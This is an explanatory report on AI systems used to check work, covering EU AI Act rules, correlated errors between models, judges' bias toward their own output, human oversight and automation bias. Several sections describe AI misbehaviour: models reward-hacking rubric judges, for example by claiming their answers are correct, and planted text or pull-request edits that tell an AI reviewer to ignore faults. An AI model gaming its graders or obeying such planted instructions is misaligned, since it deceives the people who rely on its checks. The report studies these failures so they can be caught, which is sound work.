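The AI requirements for aviation and machinery instead come from each sector's own laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The Commission must also add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

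Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private university could therefore keep using an exam marker put on the market in early 2027 without the provider ever having to meet the accuracy requirement, as long as the design didn't change significantly. DO-330 is stricter because a tool's age doesn't exempt it from qualification.

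### What does the Act require of AI that judges work?

The EU AI Act requires very little of AI checking tools in most cases. Annex III has no category for AI that reviews scientific papers, approves code or audits companies' accounts. The draft gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The AI isn't high-risk under the law-enforcement category, because the firm is acting on its own behalf and not for the police. AI judges used in safety evaluations of AI models come under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't specifically require anyone to validate the judges.

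AI that produces papers, code or accounts is usually outside the high-risk class too, so the Act doesn't hold producers to a higher standard of accuracy than checkers in these fields. It does require providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output as AI-generated. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. It may cover a review written by AI, but it doesn't require anyone to tell a paper's readers or a program's users that AI approved the work.

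The Act is much stricter about a tool that checks work if the tool is also used to evaluate the worker. The draft treats the quality of someone's work as part of their performance. An AI code reviewer that shows its comments only to the developer would normally be a support tool, outside the high-risk class. If the vendor also sells it for use in staff appraisals, it becomes high-risk and the vendor will have to meet the accuracy requirements once they apply, even though a security flaw the tool missed would do the same damage in either case.

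## How do AI checkers fail when nobody checks them?

An AI checker that nobody tests may overlook the same faults as the producer or the other checkers around it. A producer may learn to satisfy it without doing better work. The checker's standards may also shift when a company updates the model or somebody rewords the prompt. These failures are hard to notice because a faulty item that the checker passes looks just like a sound one.

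### Would a second AI check catch what the first one missed?

A second check helps most if it tends to miss different faults. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and ρ (rho) the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of faults that gets past both:

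joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The share of faults that two checks both miss is the share they would miss if their errors were unrelated, plus an extra share they miss because they make some of the same errors. Suppose each check misses 20% of faults. Together they miss 4% if their errors are unrelated, 12% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1, when the second check adds nothing. In the Django experiment, the correlation between the misses of Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort works out to about 0.57.

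Language models share many errors, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a test of Colombian law, the figure was 87%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

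Stronger models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this even after accounting for models that shared a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models by comparing each with similarly capable models from other developers. Both studies relied on multiple-choice tests, where a mistake in the answer key would make all the best models look wrong together. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

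Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 maths problems with open answers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%, apparently because some problems make every model fail at once. With only 17 such problems, the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

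Panels of AI judges run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

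All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Nine judges of similar accuracy who made their errors independently would almost never all agree on a wrong answer, so the unanimity was less reassuring than it sounds. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "wrong" verdicts only sided with a human minority. But the "Coin Flip" audit also found near-unanimous wrong verdicts in safety tests.

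Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

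The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two checks that each miss 20% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate by 1.6 percentage points. Halving one check's miss rate instead reduces the joint miss rate by 3.4 points. A team choosing a second checker should therefore care more about how accurate it is than about who made it.

People's errors may vary more from person to person than models' errors do from model to model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. These correlations don't measure whether people make different mistakes from models, which is what matters when a person checks an AI's verdict.

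### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Many AI checkers fail, partly because a judge that makes the same mistake as the producer will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had models mark answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

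A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier studies often confused this with bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by looking only at work that objectively fails. They had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results.

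GPT-5 was right 97% of the time when judging programs. But among programs that failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly approve its own as those written by an unrelated model. A model that can recognize a bug might not write it in the first place, so the bugs in its own programs are probably the ones it is worst at spotting. GPT-5 was an extreme case, and the ratio was below 2 for nine of the 12 judges.

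An AI code reviewer that is very accurate overall could therefore miss a much larger share of the errors in code it wrote itself. This is a concern because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found many pull requests in which one product both wrote and reviewed the code.

Hiding the producer's name does little to stop AI judges favouring their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared AI judges' rankings of their own answers to medical questions with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so they evidently didn't need a name to favour their own work. A panel helps more. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

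To detect this bias, a company has to measure its judge's miss rate separately for each producer.

### What does a model learn from an imperfect judge?

AI companies use judges to train models as well as to test them. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge rewards something other than quality, the model learns to produce that instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending to deceive.

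Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how reward hacking develops (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also graded the answers. Among the rubric points for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit from GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

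On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores didn't reveal this decline, because they kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

The judge did not change during training. Before training, it agreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 83% of verdicts about the model's medical answers. Training then moved the model towards answers that the judge graded wrongly, such as those that met only one of two requirements or touched on the right topic without making the required point. A validation result can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the judge, because the producer adapts to the judge.

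A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The rejected share of new credit stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. But the stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. The stronger models rated the trained model's answers higher when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but the stronger models rated them less accurate and less concise.

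Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave the judge a flaw, a bonus for something irrelevant such as self-praise, so that they could follow its effects. They also recorded the score without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one and as late as step 478 in another, so its absence early in training doesn't rule it out later. After training on medical questions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 with no training.

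*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar flaw that nobody had planted. A model won credit from a judge by claiming that its answers were correct. The researchers then told the judge to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each point it credited. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though the new prompt may also have been stricter in other ways.

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a growing gap between two judges' scores for the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 training steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A generous judge raises all its scores by a similar amount, so generosity alone can't explain why its scores rise while the other judge's fall. This method won't reveal a flaw that both judges share.

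Similar pressure can arise outside training. At OpenAI, Codex revises each change until the AI reviewers approve it. If a fault survives every revision and the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing it each time, the reviewer has a 67% chance of approving the change within five rounds. The real figure should be lower, because revisions often remove faults and a reviewer that has noticed a fault will probably notice it again.

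### Can people steer the checker directly?

Someone who expects an AI system to read their work can put instructions for it in the text, such as a hidden request for a favourable review in a manuscript. ICML's trap for reviewers shows that planted text can influence real reviews, but the trap's text requested only harmless wording, so it doesn't show how often planted text could change a verdict.

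AI graders can resist crude manipulation. Deng and colleagues replaced students' science answers with text meant to win marks, such as orders to the grader or claims about the answer's quality, and the grader rejected more than 90% of them. Swapping words for synonyms in real answers hurt its accuracy more than any other rewording or typing error they tried, sometimes because the synonym changed the meaning. The replacement texts were easy to reject because they contained no real answer. A plausible paper with one serious flaw and a line planted to sway the grader would be a harder test.

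In code review, a developer may not have to hide anything, because a pull request can now change the instructions for its own review. Teams can give Copilot written instructions, for example to apply a security checklist. Copilot used to read them from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so a new instruction had to be merged before it took effect. In July 2026, GitHub switched to the version in the pull request itself, to make new instructions easier to test.

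The risk was modest while Copilot could only comment. Since September, its approval can satisfy a merge requirement, so a developer could tell it to ignore the kind of fault that the change contains. GitHub warns that Copilot doesn't follow every instruction perfectly, so it might flag the fault anyway. The edit to its instructions would also be visible in the pull request, but if Copilot gives the only required approval, nobody has to look at that edit before the merge.

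A team can close most of this gap by requiring a person to approve any change to the instruction files, which according to GitHub include AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Teams also use those files to instruct coding agents, so an edit to one may look routine.

### How much do verdicts change when the model does?

A new version of a model can apply a very different standard to the same work. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 AI models review papers submitted to the ICLR 2027 conference, before the conference decided which to accept. Five were versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026, and all five reviewed the same two dozen or so papers.

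| Reviewer | Share of reviews favouring acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. Chance explains little of this, because running the same model again changed the outcome for at most five of the two dozen papers. Telling both Opus versions to favour roughly the top 30% of submissions still left a gap of 79 points.

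Much of the change was in the models' threshold for favouring a paper. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked 57 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they favoured differed by 44 percentage points. In reviews that Guo had rewritten in neutral language, the newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. Another AI model judged that the papers supported 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older one's. Guo will compare the reviews with the conference's decisions, due on 16 December.

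If a journal had chosen a passing score using Opus 4.6 and its supplier then switched to Opus 5.5, the journal would start rejecting many papers it would previously have sent to an editor. Other updates make a judge more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in AI essay graders, and all five changed how severely the graders marked, in no consistent direction. Agreement with human scores clearly rose in two cases and fell in two.

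Small changes to a prompt can also affect the results. Guo's prompt included a sentence telling the models not to inflate or deflate their scores. Removing it raised the share of favourable reviews by 8 to 21 points in the four models tested.

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison even when the model hasn't changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran the same comparisons ten times with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict about 5% of the time across all items, and about 40% of the time on items where its verdict ever changed. Across all items, the rates for the four judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The main judge's overall winners stayed the same in every run.

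Stable totals are not enough to make a gate reliable, because a gate acts on each verdict separately. An author whose paper is wrongly rejected isn't helped when someone else's is wrongly accepted. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that 21% of individual results changed on an identical rerun, while the total moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because the individual changes mostly cancelled out.

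A team that watches only the pass rate can't tell whether the checker has become more lenient or the producer has improved. It can spot a change in the checker's standards by running the checker on the same labelled items after every update.

### Why do misses stay hidden?

A false alarm from an AI checker usually gives someone a reason to complain, but a missed fault is recorded only as a pass. If the fault surfaces later, people can trace it through the code or the accounts to whoever made it, and may never ask which check missed it.

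When faults are rare, the pass rate gives little warning that a checker is missing more of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty, if the checker's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, it accepts 50 faulty changes instead of 20, but the pass rate rises only from 83% to 86%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how many errors stay hidden in a simple case. They paired each false claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If a model accepts both claims, anyone can tell that it is wrong about one of them without knowing which is true. If it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, it is wrong about both, but its answers are consistent, so comparing them doesn't reveal the errors.

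When two models had both accepted a false claim in their written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The remaining errors looked the same as agreement on a true claim. Checking for contradictions also works less well for more consistent models, because more of their errors produce no contradiction.

Anthropic's failed search for loopholes in its training environments is an example of a check failing in actual use, because only the model's behaviour during training revealed the loopholes it missed.

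### Which failures matter most?

The table ranks these failures by how many decisions one fault can affect, how soon someone would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It has no separate row for hidden misses, because they make all the other failures last longer.

| Failure | Decisions affected | When someone would notice | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared errors | Every item of the same kind, in every check that uses similar models | Often only when the fault causes harm | Only if nobody has yet relied on the work | Benchmarks and experiments |
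| 2. Training against a flawed judge | Every answer the trained model gives | When people or a different judge regrade its answers | Easily before release, by returning to an earlier version | Research training runs |
| 3. A new model version or prompt | Every verdict after the change | Quickly if the pass rate jumps, slowly if only misses increase | Often, by checking the same items again | Experiments with commercial models, some on live conference submissions |
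| 4. Planted text or edited instructions | Usually one item at a time | When a person reads the text or the instructions | Often, if the work isn't yet in use | Real reviews for planted text, but only a documented opportunity for edited instructions |

Shared errors come first because adding more AI checks may not remove them, and each extra approval makes people more confident. But the evidence for them comes from tests, so their size in a working code review or audit is still unknown. Training against a flawed judge can also do widespread damage, but a developer has a good chance of catching it before release.

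The order will differ from gate to gate. Edited instructions may be the greatest threat to a public software project that accepts changes from strangers, because a single malicious change can be enough.

### Do AI checkers beat the human checks they replace?

AI checkers may do better than the people they replace in some cases, but testing this directly would require measuring the same checking process before and after the switch. The closest comparison comes from peer review, where human reviewers are a weak standard to beat. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's score had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

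Guo tested whether an AI model's ranking of papers agreed with two human reviewers better than a third reviewer's score did. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.44 on 99 papers, compared with 0.23 for the third reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, compared with 0.14. In the main analysis, the margins of error just include no difference. A model can also agree with reviewers without catching errors, since all of them may miss the same one.

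Even a good AI reviewer can be a poor filter for papers if the venue uses the wrong part of its output. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers the same rating, 2 out of 4, but its estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions were much more informative. A conference that relied on the ratings would have learned almost nothing about which of those papers were better.

Elsewhere, AI judges have matched or beaten non-expert graders, and Claude's feedback on draft papers contained fewer incorrect claims than feedback from paid experts. Those tests compared grading and feedback side by side and didn't measure the effect of removing a gate's human check. For code, Opus's 45% miss rate at high effort in the Django experiment would be better than that of a colleague who misses 60% of such faults, but worse than that of one who misses 20%.

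## Does keeping a human responsible make up for an unchecked AI checker?

Keeping a human responsible only partly makes up for an unchecked AI checker. People who sign off on an AI system's work catch some of its mistakes, but in two of the most relevant recent experiments they missed more than half. As the AI improves, its mistakes become rarer, so people have less reason to look closely. Some ways of organising the work help, but few rules require them.

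Most rules for AI checkers, such as ICMJE's for reviewers, rely on human sign-off. Sign-off makes up for an untested checker only if the person who signs can tell when the AI is wrong, has time to check its output, and has a reason to overrule it.

### Can people tell when the AI is wrong?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an AI agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automated checks had missed. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The ICML reviewers who said they had verified AI output carefully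 may have been overconfident too.

Programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the faults, compared with 17% for beginners, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people oversee an AI judge. Twelve people with teaching experience rated educational videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and its reasons for them. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones. The AI also caught a mistake about cell division that all 12 raters had accepted.

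Doctors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious cases. One group could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the first 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

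The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same problem. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%.

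Studies that record people's opinions before they see the AI's advice can isolate the harm from wrong advice, and they tend to find less harm than studies that don't. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. In another 29, good advice led them to correct a wrong answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

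*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. AI advice improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them. But a count of diagnoses that AI made worse leaves out mistakes the pathologists would have made anyway, so it doesn't give the miss rate of the pathologist and AI together.

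How much people rely on AI varies with the task and the people. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. A rule that assumes whoever is held responsible will notice the AI's mistakes therefore needs evidence from the people and work it covers.

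### Why are a good checker's mistakes harder to find?

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying that one was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The shift wasn't reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices.

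An AI checker that is usually right makes faults rare among the items it passes to a human reviewer. Suppose a team receives 1,000 items a day, of which 20 are faulty. The AI rejects 15 of the faulty items and passes the other five, along with all 980 sound ones. The faulty share falls from 2% to about 0.5%, or one item in 197. A better AI that passed only one faulty item would leave the reviewer looking for one in 981.

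The AI's verdict can make the problem worse. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had students look for simulated cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. The students missed more of the cancers the AI had failed to flag than of those it had flagged. The gap was larger when the AI gave a verdict on every image than when it gave one only on suspicious images. An AI checker that marks each acceptable item "pass" resembles the AI that gave a verdict on every image.

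This evidence comes from people searching images, so the effect on someone reading code or accounts may differ. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies exaggerate the shift. They suggest that laboratory experiments may also overstate it because participants often learn after every image whether they were right, which makes them more aware of how rare the targets are. Most workplaces don't provide such immediate feedback.

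### How long would it take to find the missed faults?

In the example, one person has two minutes for each item. To find the five faulty items the AI missed, they would have to recheck the 985 items it passed, which would take almost 33 hours a day. In an eight-hour shift they could recheck only 240, which would contain 1.2 faulty items on average.

They would also have to notice the fault in the time available. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault that is present is 1 − e^(−V/κ). V is the time spent on the item, and κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find a fault. If κ is five minutes, as in one of Lijo's examples, a two-minute look finds about 33% of faults.

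| What the reviewers do with the 985 passed items | Hours of work a day | Faulty items found, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve them all unread | 0 | 0 |
| Spend two minutes each on 240 of them | 8 | 0.4 |
| Spend two minutes on every item | 33 | 1.6 |
| Spend 15 minutes on every item | 246 | 4.8 |

One person working a normal day would find about two missed faults a week. Finding nearly all of them would take 31 people. In the model, people search just as hard when faults are rare, so the real figures may be worse.

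The programmers' experience also suggests that two minutes can be too short. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault.

### Does the person have a reason to look?

A reviewer who approves all 985 of a day's items unread will be right 99.5% of the time, because only five are faulty. If they read the items and mistakenly question 2% of the sound ones, they will raise about 20 false alarms that day. Colleagues will notice the false alarms at once, but many of the missed faults may never be traced to the reviewer.

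In Lijo's model, each check takes κ minutes, fixing a fault caught now takes R minutes, and dealing with a missed fault later takes c minutes. Checking saves time overall only when the faulty share is above κ / (c − R). With κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. The faulty share in the example is 0.5%, so a reviewer trying to save time overall shouldn't check at all.

Liability can change this by making a missed fault more costly to the person or firm responsible. If c rises to 6,000 minutes, the optimal review time in the model is nine minutes per item, or 148 hours a day. The reviewer then has a good reason to look but still only two minutes per item. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but not on people, who may respond to liability in a less calculated way.

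### What does the EU AI Act ask of the overseer?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, it doesn't apply yet and won't usually cover AI that reviews papers or code.

Under the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names.

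Knowing that an AI can be wrong may not be enough to keep people from following its mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but their scores still fell. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, although a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if nobody has measured it.

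Article 14 of the EU AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can display a warning, but the deployer decides how much time the overseer has.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This double check protects people from false matches, but it can't reveal anyone the system failed to identify, because the two people review only the matches.

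### Can human oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. They also let agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseer. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

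The same could happen with AI checkers. A journal that makes an editor responsible for an AI screening tool may feel less need to measure how often the tool is wrong. If the tool then misses a fabricated image, the journal can blame the editor, who had no way of knowing the tool's miss rate.

However, sign-off also assigns liability, which can give an organisation a reason to test its tools. The largest UK audit firms, for example, are responsible for their audit opinions and test their tools, but those tests would not show how many misstatements a tool misses.

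Liability works less well when it falls on someone who can't test the tool or doesn't check its output. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, yet courts have dealt with a growing number of filings that cite cases invented by AI, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). In one instance, neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed the invented cases. The trial court relied on them in an order, which an appeal court later overturned. These decisions record only the failures, so they can't show how many lawyers checked their citations for fear of the consequences.

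### Which designs help people catch the AI's mistakes?

One option is to have people judge the work before they see the AI's verdict. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research on cancer screening in which people relied too heavily on AI marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image instead of after a first decision. The raters in the EduPanel study also judged first, and they changed their score only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error. When the AI's advice was genuine, their ratings moved closer to the reference scores, though some of that improvement may have come from rating the videos a second time.

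Having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's opinion doesn't always lead to a better diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but working with the AI wasn't clearly better than using the AI alone. Judging first also takes as long as an ordinary human review, so it suits an added check but does little for a team that adopted AI to reduce the time people spend reviewing.

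An option that takes less work is to give a random sample of passed items to a second person who doesn't know the first verdicts. The second reviewer may catch some faults, though Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) that studies disagree on whether a second reader reduces misses of rare targets. The team can also use the sample to estimate how many faults are getting through. The estimate would take time, because in the example a second reviewer who looked at 50 passed items a day would need about eight weeks to encounter ten faulty ones.

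Teams can also plant known faults among the real items and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Airports in many countries do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested the method on students searching for rare letters. In one experiment, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68% to 76% without significantly increasing false alarms. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version, which used short bursts of frequent targets, did raise false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better at detecting cancers than having two people screen each image.

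The planted faults must also resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters but planted only one of them, people got no better at detecting the other. A software team that planted only simple bugs might make reviewers better at finding those, but not the subtle security flaws that the AI actually missed. It would be better to plant faults that the AI has missed before.

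Faults also have to be planted often. In the programming study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. In the example, planting 20 faults a day would raise the faulty share of what the reviewer sees from 0.5% to 2.5%. Checking all of them would take the reviewer 40 extra minutes a day, and the team would learn how many the reviewer caught.

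Explanations and better displays are less promising. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

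## Why would rules for AI producers come first?

Some fields may have no lag, and no single explanation fits all four, but two have the most support. The first is that rule-makers tend to extend duties people already had. The second is that a shortage of human reviewers gives institutions reason to restrict AI producers and welcome AI checkers. Public scandals, trust in safeguards and secrecy each explain some of the lag, while the difficulty of measuring a checker explains surprisingly little.

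### Are producers' failures easier to see?

Anyone can read a bad report written by an AI, but a bad check by an AI usually stays inside an organisation. If scandals drive rules, we would expect rules for AI producers first, and rules for AI checkers only after a checker has failed in public.

A well-known scandal about AI as a producer involved Deloitte's Australian firm. In July 2025 the Australian government published the firm's 237-page review of the system used to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, noticed that the review credited one of his colleagues with a book that didn't exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the errors didn't affect its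 findings.

The review was itself a check, and it used AI both to check and to produce text, with more scrutiny beforehand for the checking. Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to Australia's finance department that it had first proposed using AI to analyse the welfare system's code. The proposal covered the risks and how to reduce them, and the client department assessed it before agreeing. At the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. These tasks led to the false references, and the letter mentions no similar approval for them.

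Deloitte wrote in the same letter that people had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. In its apology the next month, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Rudge could immediately recognise an invented book, but an outsider would have had much more trouble spotting a mistake in the code analysis, and the letter gives no error rate for that analysis.

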